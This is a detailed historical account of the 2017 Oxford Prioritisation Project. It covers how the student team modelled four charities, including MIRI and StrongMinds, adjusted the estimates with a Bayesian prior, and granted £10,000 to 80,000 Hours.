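# The Oxford Prioritisation Project of 2017

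## January to spring 2017: the founding, the team and the choice of four charities

The Oxford Prioritisation Project was a group of student volunteers at the University of Oxford who worked from January to May 2017 to decide where a donation of £10,000 would do the most good. They built cost-effectiveness models of four organisations and gave the whole sum to one of them, 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that help others. They also published 38 blog posts on their reasoning.

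The Project grew out of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find which ways of helping others do the most good. The movement was young but well funded. According to the Global Priorities Institute (2019), a research centre at Oxford, a single funder in the movement, the Open Philanthropy Project, had made more than 500 grants since 2012, worth over $500 million.

Anyone spending on that scale has to choose between problems as well as between charities. Cause prioritisation means comparing problems and organisations to decide where money or work does the most good. A donor can compare two malaria charities by the deaths each prevents per pound, but has no such common measure to start from when comparing malaria charities with animal welfare or research on the safety of artificial intelligence. In December 2017 Greaves and MacAskill, in *A research agenda for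 the Global Priorities Institute*, put cause prioritisation first among three broad areas of research for academics to take up.

The £10,000 came from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), an Oxford charity that supports the movement and its local groups. CEA also paid about £500 for snacks, drinks and a final event. In *Oxford Prioritisation Project Review* (2017), published that October, the Project's two leaders, Lagerros and Sittler, guessed that the real cost to CEA was low. They reasoned that CEA would otherwise have spent the £10,000 on something else useful. If the students were also likely to choose a good organisation, one not several times less cost-effective than CEA's alternative, then CEA risked only the difference in value between the two uses.

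CEA risked even less than that, because 80,000 Hours was part of CEA and the money went back into the organisation that had supplied it. In its *Annual review Dec 2016* (2016), 80,000 Hours put its budget at about 22% of that of "the rest of CEA". This supports the leaders' view of the cost, but it also makes the grant poor evidence of whether a student group can find good uses for money that its funder would have overlooked.

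The four organisations that the Project modelled had little in common in their daily work in 2017:

- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, did basic technical research on how to make smarter-than-human AI safe, and its senior staff, according to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), had come to think such systems might arrive sooner than they had supposed.
- 80,000 Hours researched which careers do the most good and passed on its findings through an online guide and a newsletter.
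- Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE), which had begun as a project of 80,000 Hours, assessed charities that help animals and recommended the best of them to donors.
- StrongMinds treated depression among women in Uganda with group talking therapy.

### Who ran it

Tom Sittler, who had never led a team before, directed the Project and worked closely with its secretary, Jacob Lagerros. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Max Dalton advised them. *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt* (Kumar, 2016) describes Cotton-Barratt as director of research at CEA, with a second affiliation at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied large-scale risks to humanity. The leaders' review counts Dalton's time among CEA's contributions. The leaders estimated that Cotton-Barratt helped for under five hours and Dalton for about fifteen, so Sittler and Lagerros did nearly all the work of running the Project.

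Cotton-Barratt also held a veto over the final grant, as a safeguard in case the Project went badly wrong and the team chose an obviously poor organisation. He said he would have been reluctant to use it. He had also evaluated MIRI, one of the eventual candidates, and in late 2016 MIRI pointed donors to his evaluation as an endorsement, in *MIRI update and fundraising case*. MIRI did not get the grant, and there is no sign that his evaluation affected the outcome.

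### What the Project was for

In January 2017, before the work began, Sittler wrote down five direct goals for the project and a sixth about what others could learn from it.

1. Publish concrete prioritisation reasoning online. Sittler thought that surprisingly few people in effective altruism explained their donation decisions in detail, and hoped that the Project's posts would teach readers something and encourage others to publish too.
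2. Produce prioritisation researchers. Outstanding members might later go to work for CEA, for Open Philanthropy or for GiveWell, a charity evaluator.
3. Train people who "earn to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary. Sittler thought that most people should simply defer to a charity evaluator, but that a large donor has reason to spend more time on the choice.
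4. Give local groups something to do. Many altruistic societies hold fundraisers or protests with negligible effects, partly to keep their members together. In a movement that prides itself on effectiveness this would look hypocritical, and Sittler knew of no one who had proposed an activity other than outreach.
5. Raise the intellectual level of local groups. Sittler considered most of the community intellectually passive, reliant on rules of thumb and on authority, and wanted more people in it who could actually follow GiveWell's spreadsheets.
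6. Find out whether a project of this kind can work at all. If it could, groups around the world might copy it and obtain the first five benefits many times over.

The list of goals does not include the good that the recipient would do with the £10,000. Sittler expected the project's value to come from deciding where to give the money, and much of it from the sixth goal. A single group in Oxford could serve that goal even if it failed, as long as the failure was informative.

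### Considerations and weighing

The first and fifth goals arose from a complaint about how people in the movement argued. Lagerros and Sittler distinguish two types of argument. A considerations-type argument supplies a new fact or piece of reasoning that should, other things being equal, move one's view in a certain direction, and sometimes gives a rough sense of how far. A weighing-type argument compares the sizes of the considerations already known and reaches an overall judgement.

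Suppose a donor is choosing between a charity that treats depression and one that prepares for pandemics. A friend points out that people get used to many physical illnesses but seldom to depression, so standard health statistics probably understate how bad depression is. This considerations-type argument favours the therapy charity by an unstated amount, so the donor still does not know where to give. To weigh the two charities, the friend would have to estimate what a course of therapy costs, how long the relief lasts, how likely a severe pandemic is and how much a further £10,000 would reduce the danger, and then choose one.

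Sittler and Lagerros believed that the movement had too many arguments that raised considerations and too few that weighed them. One reason they gave is that raising considerations involves more new ideas and requires fewer questionable judgement calls. A writer who weighs considerations has to commit to numbers that any reader can attack. The two leaders saw the same imbalance in Oxford's student group, to which both belonged. It ran introductory events, raised funds, and met socially to discuss philosophy and well-known arguments, often the extreme ones. Sittler and Lagerros wanted to hear what individuals believed about the central questions and what would change their minds. They also hoped members would do small research projects of three to twenty hours and put the results online.

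The £10,000 was meant to make the group reach a decision. Because it had to name a recipient by May, it could not keep collecting considerations indefinitely without weighing them, as a discussion group can. The leaders did not expect to develop many new concepts, but they thought they could still help the best-informed people in the movement by turning existing research into a ranking that a donor could act on.

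Dalton was not convinced, and commented on a draft of the review that weighing-type arguments tend to change people's views less. He wrote that the changes also tend to matter less, partly because people mostly use such arguments "where you're picking between two good options". If so, a shortage of them matters little. He said he held this view only loosely, and the leaders agreed that reasonable people could differ.

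The objection is stronger when the good options are close together in cost-effectiveness. If two respectable charities differ by a tenth, carefully weighing them is wasted effort, and finding a problem that nobody has thought about would be worth far more. If they differ by a factor of a hundred, choosing correctly is worth nearly as much as the better charity's whole output. The Project's own models later gave estimates for the four shortlisted organisations that were about two orders of magnitude apart. This weakens Dalton's objection to the extent that one trusts the models, which the leaders themselves called extremely speculative.

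### Recruiting the team

Sittler and Lagerros chose the team entirely from an online application form. They expected to know most of the applicants because both were close to Oxford's effective altruism community, but many applications came from strangers, a few of whom joined the team. The leaders concluded that many people in Oxford were interested in effective altruism but found nothing in the local group's programme worth attending.

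The application form asked for a CV, a research question that the applicant expected to meet during the Project, with a plan for answering it, and a Fermi estimate of the total length of the waterslides in the United States. A Fermi estimate is a rough calculation that breaks an unfamiliar quantity into parts that are easier to guess. An applicant might guess that the country has 1,000 water parks, each with ten slides of 100 metres, which gives 1,000 kilometres. Any of these guesses could be well off, but the exercise tests whether a person can find a sensible chain of quantities to multiply. A model of a charity's cost-effectiveness is a longer chain of the same sort.

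Because of the second goal, the leaders deliberately took several people who were talented and interested but knew little about effective altruism. The Project would probably make little difference to someone already heading for a career in prioritisation research, but a beginner who took up such a career might not have done so without it. The team's knowledge turned out to be more uneven than the leaders had planned. When they began talking to the new members in person, they found that they had overestimated many applicants' knowledge from their written applications.

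The leaders set aside several weeks at the start to bring the less experienced members up to speed. They drew up a list of concepts from prioritisation research, and team members took turns giving short presentations on them. The leaders also assigned reading to particular people. Otherwise, they relied on members to learn from each other and by doing the work. By the leaders' account, this had very little effect, and all but one of the members who started behind stayed roughly where they were.

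### From a first answer to a shortlist

The team chose a provisional grantee early in the Project. Sittler reports in *Oxford Prioritisation Project: Version 0* that they set a deadline of 19 February, five weeks in, for naming one with some justification. They borrowed the idea of a "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that works, and tried to act as if the whole Project were only five weeks long. The imitation was imperfect because they planned to make the final decision by consensus but did not try to reach consensus in February. Around the same time, they moved discussion of their posts to the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main online message board, after comments on their shared documents had become too scattered to follow.

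At this stage, any organisation working on any problem could in principle receive the grant, and the leaders expected this freedom to motivate people. They also expected that having £10,000 to give away would lead members to investigate whatever might change the decision and leave aside topics they merely enjoyed. Because members had nothing personally to gain or lose from where the grant went, each also pledged a secret amount of their own money to the eventual recipient. The pledges ranged from £0 to £200, at most a fiftieth of the grant. The leaders later doubted that the pledges had changed much, since this money too would go to charity.

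Attendance at meetings began to fall and kept falling until the end. More members than the leaders had expected had health or family problems, and others lost motivation, perhaps because they could see so little progress. From about the halfway point, which would be March, Sittler and Lagerros spent most of their effort on keeping the team from dissolving. They write that four of nine team members had dropped out by the end, but also that three of seven members answered their survey after the Project. They do not explain the difference. The seven may exclude the two leaders, but that is a guess, and it would not settle whether the four who dropped out received the survey.

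These problems changed how the shortlist was chosen. The whole team was supposed to identify, by some principled method, the organisations with the highest expected impact. Instead, Sittler and Lagerros picked four themselves, without consulting the team. They relied partly on their hunches about expected impact and partly on how much they thought anyone would learn from building a quantitative model of each organisation. They later called the choice a "highly subjective and under-justified judgement call", but were satisfied with it given how few team members were left to do the work.

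The second criterion limits what can be concluded from the final decision. An organisation could be chosen because it posed an interesting modelling problem, and a more effective one could be left out because its model would have been dull or would have repeated another. The Project never compared 80,000 Hours with the wider field it had set out to search, and the leaders' reasons for preferring these four to the rest remained mostly hunches. The smaller task was, however, one that a reduced team could finish. Motivation, if anything, rose after the goal shrank, and the remaining members began building the four models.

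## Spring 2017: the models of MIRI, 80,000 Hours, Animal Charity Evaluators and StrongMinds

The team had already tried building models after its first ranking in February. Most members had defended a favourite charity in writing and listed what would change their minds. They then had four days to consider one another's reasons, but nobody changed their view. Sittler suspected that most of the team, himself included, had no worked-out beliefs about the facts behind their rankings and had been borrowing the most convincing answer they could find in other people's writing. He asked each member to pick a measure of their favourite charity's impact and estimate it from memory, without consulting the internet or their own earlier posts. He thought a model didn't need numbers, but that using them made it hard to be vague.

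The team produced the four full models in the last few weeks of the Project. According to Lagerros and Sittler, the team settled the final inputs in one session of about six hours, which Lagerros thought may have been as valuable as the first few weeks combined. With each model, the team estimated how much good one organisation would do with $10,000, a little less than the £10,000 they had to give.

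### The common unit and the use of ranges

The Project expressed relief from depression, better lives for farm animals and a lower chance of human extinction in a single unit, the human-equivalent, wellbeing-adjusted life-year (HEWALY). The adjustment for wellbeing is similar to how health economics counts a year in poor health as a fraction of a year in good health. If a year of severe depression is worth 0.35 of a healthy year, preventing the depression gains 0.65 of a healthy year.

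"Human-equivalent" means that a year of an animal's life counts as some fraction of a human year. Suppose that 100 hen-years equal one human year. A charity that turns 1,000 hen-years from worthless to fully good then gains ten HEWALYs. If the weight is ten times smaller, it gains one. No experiment can settle the weight, because it depends on how much a hen feels and on how one compares that with human feeling. One reader asked how the Project did the "human equivalent" part. Lagerros and Sittler do not give the weights in their review.

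The team entered uncertain inputs as probability distributions instead of single numbers. For example, they put the cost of employing a MIRI researcher for a whole career at $1 million to $3 million. The distribution was lognormal, which means that a value of half the midpoint is as likely as a value of double it. If the range covers the middle 90% of possibilities, the average is about $1.8 million.

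To calculate with such inputs, a computer usually draws one value at random from each range, works through the whole chain, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a spread of results. A few enormous draws can pull the average far above the typical result, which matters a good deal for MIRI.

### MIRI: from researcher time to the far future

The Project explained its reasoning on MIRI in *A model of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In the model, a donation pays for research, which makes MIRI more likely to solve the problems it has set itself, and a solution lowers the chance that advanced AI destroys humanity's future. The value of the donation is the reduction in that chance multiplied by the years of life at stake.

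If a career costs $1.8 million, $10,000 buys about 1/180 of one, or two months out of thirty years. A researcher costs more than their salary because of administration and office space. In its comparisons of problems, 80,000 Hours implicitly used about $100,000 per worker per year, at which $1.8 million would fund eighteen years. One could argue for a higher or lower figure, but moving from one end of the range to the other changes the final result only threefold.

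The next step, the chance that MIRI would solve its research agenda, is much less certain. The team described it with a beta distribution, which is used for quantities between 0 and 1. They chose the parameters 10 and 45, which give an average of 10/55, or 18%, and put about nine-tenths of the probability between 10% and 27%. Some of the model's inputs came from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, apparently including an estimate of 1% a year that the post called "pretty made up". The model did not use this estimate directly, but if it means a yearly chance of success, about twenty years at that rate would give 18%.

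One reader thought 18% wildly optimistic. He considered MIRI's problems harder than almost any of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous questions in mathematics. One of those, the Poincaré conjecture, had taken academic mathematicians about a century, he pointed out. He suggested that a small team working outside academia had a chance of around one in a million. Another reader replied that this was many orders of magnitude below the rate at which researchers solve the questions they set themselves, and that nothing in MIRI's work so far suggested such slow progress.

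The Project's distribution effectively excludes the sceptic's view. With parameters of 10 and 45, the probability of a value as low as one in a million is effectively zero, so the range covers uncertainty about whether the chance is 10% or 27% but ignores the possibility that the whole approach is hopeless. Including that possibility would have changed the average surprisingly little. If the sceptic has a 50% chance of being right, the average falls from 18% to 9%, and MIRI's expected value halves. Cutting that value by a factor of a thousand would require near certainty that he is right. The same reader also objected that the curve was lopsided and said he would have started from a symmetrical one, but a symmetrical beta distribution has an average of 50%, which would have made MIRI look nearly three times better.

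A solution also has to reach the people who build advanced AI. The sceptic doubted that Google, Microsoft or the American and Chinese governments would adopt MIRI's framework instead of their own. The reply was that MIRI need not build anything itself, since it could give Google an insight that led the company to do something safer. This makes success much easier, but it also makes it harder to judge how much credit MIRI deserves. MIRI might even draw money away from more fruitful research. Someone else asked whether anyone had modelled other ways of reducing the danger, such as persuading future AI researchers to be careful, which might gain time and bring more people into the field.

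The last input is the number of years of life that a catastrophe would prevent. The Project used about 10¹⁷ person-years, which is ten billion people living for ten million years. With this input, the average result was 2.05 billion HEWALYs per $10,000. If each of those years is worth about one HEWALY, a $10,000 donation reduces the risk by about two in a hundred million (2.05 billion divided by 10¹⁷). For a researcher's entire career, the reduction is roughly four in a million. In the model, MIRI therefore has only a very small effect on the risk, and the result is huge because that effect is multiplied by so many years of life.

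A commenter complained that he could see no justification for putting the size of the future at 10¹⁷, and asked what would happen if the figure were 10¹¹ or 10⁵⁰. Because the model multiplies its earlier terms by this figure, using 10¹¹ would make the result a million times smaller, and using 10⁵⁰ would make it 10³³ times larger.

| Person-years at stake | Compared with the Project's figure | HEWALYs per $10,000 |
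|---|---|---|
| 10¹¹ | a million times smaller | about 2,000 |
| 10¹⁷ | the same | about 2 billion |
| 10⁵⁰, with a probability of 0.1% | 10³⁰ times larger | about 2 × 10³⁹ |
| 10⁵⁰ | 10³³ times larger | about 2 × 10⁴² |

The commenter recommended a sensitivity analysis, changing one input at a time to see which ones affect the result most, and then breaking those inputs into smaller parts that are easier to estimate.

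The two alternatives are not equally plausible. The smaller figure, 10¹¹ person-years, is about twelve years of the present world population. It is a reasonable best guess only if one expects humanity to end very soon anyway, or gives almost no weight to people born later. The larger figure comes from the possibility that humanity settles other galaxies. Another reader noted that the Project's upper bound was about ten orders of magnitude below the most conservative estimate by Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who has written on how many lives the future could hold. The reader thought this gap made all the other uncertainty look trivial.

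The defence was that settlement on that scale could be very improbable. The objector answered that even a one-in-a-million chance was far too high to help this defence, and that the Project should have allowed at least a 0.1% chance of more than 10⁵⁰ years of human life. The arithmetic supports him, since a one-in-a-million chance of 10⁵⁰ years is worth 10⁴⁴ years on average. The probability would have to fall to one in 10³³ for the average to be only 10¹⁷ years, and hardly anyone can claim to be that sure about future technology.

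Accepting his argument is also uncomfortable, however. With 10⁴⁷ expected years at stake, any organisation with the slightest influence on human survival beats every organisation without one, and the quality of its work no longer affects the comparison with StrongMinds. A figure of 10¹⁷ keeps the comparison within bounds, but only because someone chose that figure. The total also depends on whether the future will be good, because only years worth living add to it. The commenter who asked for the sensitivity analysis remarked that people have no idea how valuable, or how bad, the far future will be.

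One team member found that thinking through the inputs, particularly Christiano's, helped them appreciate the importance of AI safety, but they would still not have relied on such a model to decide on a donation to MIRI. The Project did not take the figure of two billion at face value either, and in May it combined each model's result with a prior.

### 80,000 Hours: what is a changed career worth?

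80,000 Hours has its effect through other people's work, so the team needed to estimate the value of a career change. The organisation scored each career change it had brought about by estimated importance, and the total was its number of impact-adjusted plan changes. Someone with a score of 1 had typically taken the Giving What We Can pledge, a public promise to give at least 10% of one's income to effective charities, because of 80,000 Hours, and would probably donate about as much as the median pledger. A score of 10 meant that the organisation would trade that change for ten changes with a score of 1.

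The Project used this exchange rate to treat every impact-adjusted plan change as one pledge. In the model, the $10,000 buys some number of plan changes, each plan change brings in the donations that Giving What We Can expected from a pledge, and the charities that receive those donations produce HEWALYs. The team therefore didn't have to value a career in government or research directly.

It also made the model inconsistent with the one for MIRI. According to 80,000 Hours, most of the people with a score of 10 were working on risks to humanity's survival or at charities that support other charities. If one of them became a safety researcher as good as MIRI's, the raw value of that career would be around 370 billion HEWALYs in the MIRI model, but only ten pledges in the 80,000 Hours model. The commenter who questioned the size of the future raised the general problem of inconsistency, and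 suggested that the team estimate how many people 80,000 Hours moved into and out of each field and apply the team's own figures for those fields.

Another reader objected that the Project already valued the pledges too highly. By its figures, a change with a score of 10 was equivalent to a donation of more than $500,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, even after allowing for donors who would have given anyway, donors who stop giving and the lower value of later donations. The reader did not believe that a university student's promise to "become a major advocate of effective causes", which could earn that score, was worth that much.

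80,000 Hours replied that the relevant figure was the average, which a few very large successes could raise a great deal. Some of the people with a score of 10 were likely to give away millions within a few years. The Global Priorities Project, which 80,000 Hours counted among its results, might have done as much good as $100 million for bed nets. One success of that size would give 200 career changes an average value of $500,000 even if the other 199 achieved nothing. 80,000 Hours added that work on survival risks was probably at least five times as cost-effective as bed nets, so $100,000 for such work would be enough to match $500,000 for bed nets.

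The reader accepted the point about averages but concluded that, if a handful of successes provide most of the value, one should estimate those successes directly instead of multiplying the value of a pledge by ten. 80,000 Hours agreed that it mainly thought about its own impact this way, though it found both approaches useful. The model's result could therefore be about right for reasons that are not in the calculation. 80,000 Hours later listed its own target on this measure as a mistake, and said that it could have foreseen some of the problems.

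A third reader thought the range of results was too narrow. The changes with a score of 10 varied widely, and a few he had looked at seemed to him worth less than a pledge, but the model gave a plan change the same spread of values as a pledge. 80,000 Hours and the team member who had worked on the model agreed that the spread should be larger. He also asked whether the model gave 80,000 Hours all the credit for each change. The organisation said it did not, because the value of a pledge already excluded money that people would have given anyway, and because 80,000 Hours did not count everyone it had influenced to take one.

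Later evidence suggests that the dollar value was too high. A score of 10 worth more than $500,000 implies more than $50,000 per pledge. In an estimate covering all pledges to date, Giving What We Can put the value of a pledge at $21,755 in 2022 dollars, with a cautious alternative of $8,990 that relies less on the small sample of people who have been giving for more than twelve years. In its evaluation for 2023–2024, it put the value at about $15,000 in 2024 dollars, with $10,000 for causing the pledge and $5,000 for keeping the person giving afterward.

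These figures are only a rough test of the Project's number. They count the money that Giving What We Can caused to reach highly effective charities, from a later and larger group of pledgers, and the organisation warns that its results are sensitive to the method. Inflation widens the gap, since $15,000 in 2024 was worth about $12,000 in 2017. 80,000 Hours defined a score of 1 by a median pledger, but a few rich donors pull the average value of a pledge above the median, so an average figure overstates what a typical score of 1 is worth. Replacing $50,000 with $12,000 in the model would cut the estimate for 80,000 Hours to about a quarter. This is a serious correction, but the size of the future can change MIRI's result much more.

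### Animal Charity Evaluators: only money that changes hands

ACE's value also depends on what other people do differently because of its advice. The Project counted only the gain when donors move money from one top charity to a better one. If $100 achieves ten HEWALYs at one recommended charity and twelve at another, a donor who moves $100 from the first to the second because of ACE's advice adds two HEWALYs.

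The commenter who had asked for a sensitivity analysis had built his own model of ACE, which included two effects that the Project's model omitted. The first was money that donors would not otherwise have given to charity. If the donor in the example would have spent the $100 on a holiday, ACE's advice adds all twelve HEWALYs, six times as much as when the donor only switches charities. The second was the new research that ACE paid for, which could improve the choices of donors and charities for years. Omitting these effects makes ACE look worse than it was, and the first could easily be the larger part of its value.

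All of this is hard to check even with hindsight. The commenter imagined looking back after ten years, when one could see whether more money had gone to the top animal charities, but not whether the donors would have given it to animal charities anyway. The team also had to convert better lives for animals into human years, so the weight given to each species affects ACE's result as directly as the size of the future affects MIRI's.

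### StrongMinds: from therapy to years of wellbeing

The StrongMinds model has the shortest chain of calculations. It divides the donation by the cost of treating one woman to get the number of women treated. It then multiplies that number by how much their depression lifts, how long the relief lasts and how much better a year without depression is, which gives the HEWALYs. None of this involves the far future or other species, and researchers can measure most of it in trials. Lagerros and Sittler do not report the values the team chose.

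Members of the team found an existing cost-effectiveness model of StrongMinds online and asked its author for a more complete version and about the inputs. The author had suggested that mental illness might be 10 to 18 times worse than people think, and a reader had asked what that could mean. The standard weight for severe depression is 0.65, where 0 is full health and 1 is as bad as death. Multiplying it by ten gives 6.5, which makes a year of severe depression several times worse than being dead, and the reader found this implausible. The alternative was to divide the remaining value of a depressed year by ten, from 0.35 to 0.035, but this raises the gain from preventing such a year only from 0.65 to 0.965, or by about half. Unless some lives are worse than death, correcting the weight for severe depression cannot make StrongMinds ten times as cost-effective. Changes to the estimates of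 treatment cost and how long the relief lasts could affect the result more.

Later assessments of StrongMinds disagree widely, even with better data. The Happier Lives Institute compares charities by their effect on how people rate their own lives. According to Grimes, in 2021 it judged StrongMinds 12 times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households, and later lowered this to 9 times after criticism. GiveWell's figure was 2.3 times. McGuire, a researcher at the institute, attributes much of the disagreement to different estimates of the effect of a single course of treatment, which GiveWell put at 1.8 wellbeing-adjusted life-years and the institute at 10.5.

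## May 2017: combining the estimates and giving the money to 80,000 Hours

Before choosing, the team adjusted the four models' estimates for uncertainty, which put 80,000 Hours ahead of MIRI. Without the adjustment, MIRI was the clear winner. Its model gave an average of 2,053,690,000 HEWALYs per $10,000, or about two billion years of healthy human life, far more than therapy could provide. But that average came from a chain of guesses, and a charity should not win merely because the guesses about it are highly uncertain.

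### Why a rough estimate needs adjusting

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, argued for such an adjustment in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He disagreed with donors who multiply several guesses together and use the result despite admitting that it is very rough, because it is as likely to be too low as too high. These donors rank charities by the estimate alone and ignore how reliable it is. Suppose that someone can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but guesses that $1,000 would save two lives if given to medical research. By the donors' rule, this person should let the child drown. Karnofsky had also met many people who thought that charities working against human extinction must be the best, since any imaginable chance of success would outweigh everything else.

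His remedy starts from how a sensible person reads reviews. A restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars is probably better than one with three reviews averaging 5. The beer-ranking website BeerAdvocate accounted for the number of reviews by adding ten imaginary ones to each beer's real ones, each scored at the site's average of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews then scored 3.97, and a beer with a hundred five-star reviews scored 4.88.

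The imaginary reviews serve as a prior, a view of how good something is likely to be before one looks at the specific evidence about it. For a charity, the prior is a probability distribution for its cost-effectiveness. The range of results from the charity's own model is the evidence distribution, and combining the two gives the posterior. As the model's range widens, the posterior moves away from the model's result and towards the prior.

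This can make a larger claim produce a smaller adjusted estimate. If the prior is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and an estimate of X has an error with a standard deviation of X, the adjusted value is X/(X² + 1). A claim of 10 then shrinks to about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 to about 0.001. Karnofsky welcomed this result because it means nobody can get money from a donor just by naming a bigger number. The result holds only when the error grows along with the claim.

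Karnofsky thought, however, that donors could rarely make this adjustment reasonably by formal calculation, and that most attempts cut the estimates far too little. BeerAdvocate knew the average score of its beers, but nobody knows the average good done per dollar by charities, or even whether a deworming charity should be grouped with other deworming charities, with health charities or with all charitable spending. Karnofsky preferred to look for strong evidence and use a good deal of intuition rather than use a spreadsheet. In the title of its own post, the Project replied to the title of his that it had cautiously taken its estimates literally.

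### How the update works

The Project could draw on *A Complete Quantitative Model for Cause Selection*, which Michael Dickens published in 2016 when he was deciding where to donate. It included a spreadsheet that carried out the adjustment. Dickens measured every programme against the cash-transfer charity GiveDirectly, so a prior median of 1 means that the typical programme of a given kind is as cost-effective as GiveDirectly. He estimated each programme's value and the uncertainty of that estimate, combined them with the prior, and planned to give to the programme with the highest posterior average.

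Both his prior and his estimates were lognormal. GiveWell had used ordinary bell curves for its illustrations, but noted that the same analysis works on logarithms. One critic pointed out that a bell-curve prior makes it practically impossible for a charity to be even ten times better than good ordinary giving, though vaccination seems to have done far better than that. A lognormal prior makes such a charity unlikely but plausible.

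For lognormal distributions the update is a weighted average of logarithms. Write m₀ for the logarithm (to base 10) of the prior's median and s₀ for the prior's spread, which is its standard deviation in powers of ten. Write m₁ and s₁ for the same quantities in the charity's own estimate. Then:

posterior m = (m₀/s₀² + m₁/s₁²) ÷ (1/s₀² + 1/s₁²)

posterior s² = 1 ÷ (1/s₀² + 1/s₁²)

The quantity 1/s² is called the precision. An estimate with half the spread has four times the precision and so gets four times the weight. The posterior median is 10 to the power m, and the posterior mean is 10 to the power (m + 1.15s²), which is always higher.

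Consider two imaginary charities and a prior with a median of 1 and a spread of 1. Charity A has an estimated median of 1,000 and a spread of 0.5, so its true value is probably within a factor of about three of the estimate. Charity B has an estimated median of a million and a spread of 3, so it could easily be a thousand times better or worse than its estimate.

| | Charity A | Charity B |
|---|---|---|
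| Estimated median | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Spread, in powers of ten | 0.5 | 3 |
| Weight on the estimate | 80% | 10% |
| Posterior median | about 251 | about 4 |
| Posterior mean | about 427 | about 43 |

For A, the posterior logarithm is 80% of 3, or 2.4, and 10 to the power 2.4 is 251. For B, it is 10% of 6, or 0.6, which gives 4. Before the update, B's median was a thousand times higher than A's, and its mean was about 2 × 10¹⁶ because its range was so wide. After the update, A has the higher median and the higher mean.

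Dickens knew of no such shortcut for the mean, so he calculated it numerically. He divided the range of possible values into slices that grew geometrically, because he had to go up to about 10⁷⁵ and nearly all the probability would have fallen into the first of a thousand equal slices. His results resembled the example. Before the update, AI safety research looked about a hundred times better than animal campaigning. But its estimate was so much less certain that after the update, animal campaigning looked about twice as good.

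### The result and the grant

The same thing happened to MIRI in the Project's calculation, but to a greater degree. Its average fell from about two billion HEWALYs per $10,000 to 180.8, a factor of eleven million. 80,000 Hours finished first with a posterior mean of 1,038, nearly six times MIRI's. Animal Charity Evaluators came third and StrongMinds last.

In a later discussion of the review by Lagerros and Sittler, a member of the team mentioned that the four estimates were two orders of magnitude apart. This can only be true of the figures after the update, because if StrongMinds' raw estimate had been within a factor of a hundred of MIRI's, a dollar spent on therapy would have bought about 2,000 years of healthy life. The gap between the best and worst charity on the shortlist therefore depends partly on the prior.

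The inputs behind these figures came from the six-hour session near the end of the Project. The two leaders found that discussion went better when people who disagreed had to say which input they would change, and when the meeting had a fixed end. The team then followed the results of the update and gave the £10,000 to 80,000 Hours, along with whatever the members had secretly pledged. Cotton-Barratt did not use his veto. No more than ten people attended the announcement.

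By February, six members had written up their views for the provisional ranking that Sittler published, and none of them put 80,000 Hours, the eventual winner, first. Two chose MIRI, two StrongMinds, one the Against Malaria Foundation and one the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to animal products. Their rankings produced a tie between MIRI and StrongMinds. In May, MIRI finished second and StrongMinds last, so the members evidently did not adjust the models to make their favourites win.

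The Good Food Institute was originally on the final shortlist, but the team found its impact too hard to model and replaced it with Animal Charity Evaluators. In the comments on *Four quantitative models, aggregation, and final decision*, a reader called this an example of measurability bias, a preference for whatever one can measure. The reader found it understandable, since it is hard to award a prize based on hunches. But it means that a charity could lose its place because its value was uncertain, before the prior could account for that uncertainty.

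### How much depends on the prior

The Project published its models and invited readers who disagreed with its prior to try their own values. It also reported that a small change to the prior would change the result. If the scale parameter, which sets the prior's spread, were above about 1.09, MIRI's posterior mean would exceed 1,038 and MIRI would beat 80,000 Hours.

That comparison holds 80,000 Hours at its original figure. A wider prior gives more weight to every charity's own estimate, so it would probably have raised the result for 80,000 Hours too, and MIRI would have needed a value somewhat higher than 1.09 to overtake it. Statisticians usually define a lognormal's scale parameter with natural logarithms, so 1.09 should be read as a factor of three. It would be a factor of twelve if it were in powers of ten, like the spread in the example.

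The two imaginary charities show why the threshold is so delicate. If only the prior's spread changes, their posterior means are as follows.

| Prior spread, in powers of ten | Charity A | Charity B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 44 | about 3 |
| 1 | about 427 | about 43 |
| 1.4 | about 820 | about 840 |
| 2 | about 1,240 | about 108,000 |

When the spread rises from 1 to 2, A's value triples and B's grows 2,500-fold. Someone who used to believe that the best charities are ten times better than typical ones, and now believes they are a hundred times better, should switch from A to B even without learning anything new about either. Karnofsky had noticed the same effect at BeerAdvocate. He believed that the site had once added more than ten imaginary reviews, and that when it reduced the number, little-known beers with high scores overtook the mainstream ones at the top of the list.

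Good data could settle the right spread, but they are scarce. When Dickens discussed the choice in a companion post, *On Priors*, a reader remarked that one obvious source, a set of published estimates for health programmes, was very rough. Dickens agreed that this was partly why he had not used it. His ranking was less sensitive to the spread than the Project's. AI safety overtook animal campaigning only when he raised the spread to three powers of ten, which he considered far too wide. He also warned that a Pareto distribution, his second choice for the prior, would make promising but poorly supported programmes look much better.

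The reader who congratulated the team most warmly on its decision post also found the result implausible. The reader argued that a donor who has found an excellent health charity, and then hears for the first time that human extinction would prevent an astronomical number of future lives, should strongly suspect that there are better places to give. With the Project's prior, the donor would hardly change their mind, because the enormous potential comes with enormous uncertainty and the prior cancels it out. The reader thought the whole point of the argument about future lives was to raise one's estimate of how much good a person can do.

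Giving different kinds of work different priors can meet this objection. *A Complete Quantitative Model for Cause Selection* allows for this, and Dickens set the median at 10 for animal campaigning and 100 for work on the far future. If charity B starts from a median of 100 while A still starts from 1, B's posterior mean rises from 43 to about 2,730, far above A's. MIRI's posterior needed to rise less than sixfold to overtake that of 80,000 Hours, and because MIRI's own estimate had so little weight, its posterior would have risen almost in proportion to the prior's median. So the grant depended on using the same prior for an organisation that works on extinction as for one that treats depression.

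It is less clear that MIRI deserved the higher prior. *Causes and uncertainty*, by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares causes, found that reducing extinction risk has astronomical value only under a select few assumptions about how the risk will develop. A donor who doubts those assumptions has reason to keep the prior low. But the Project's reader was right that the size of the future matters for a whole class of charities, which an update misses if it treats that size as one more source of error in MIRI's estimate.

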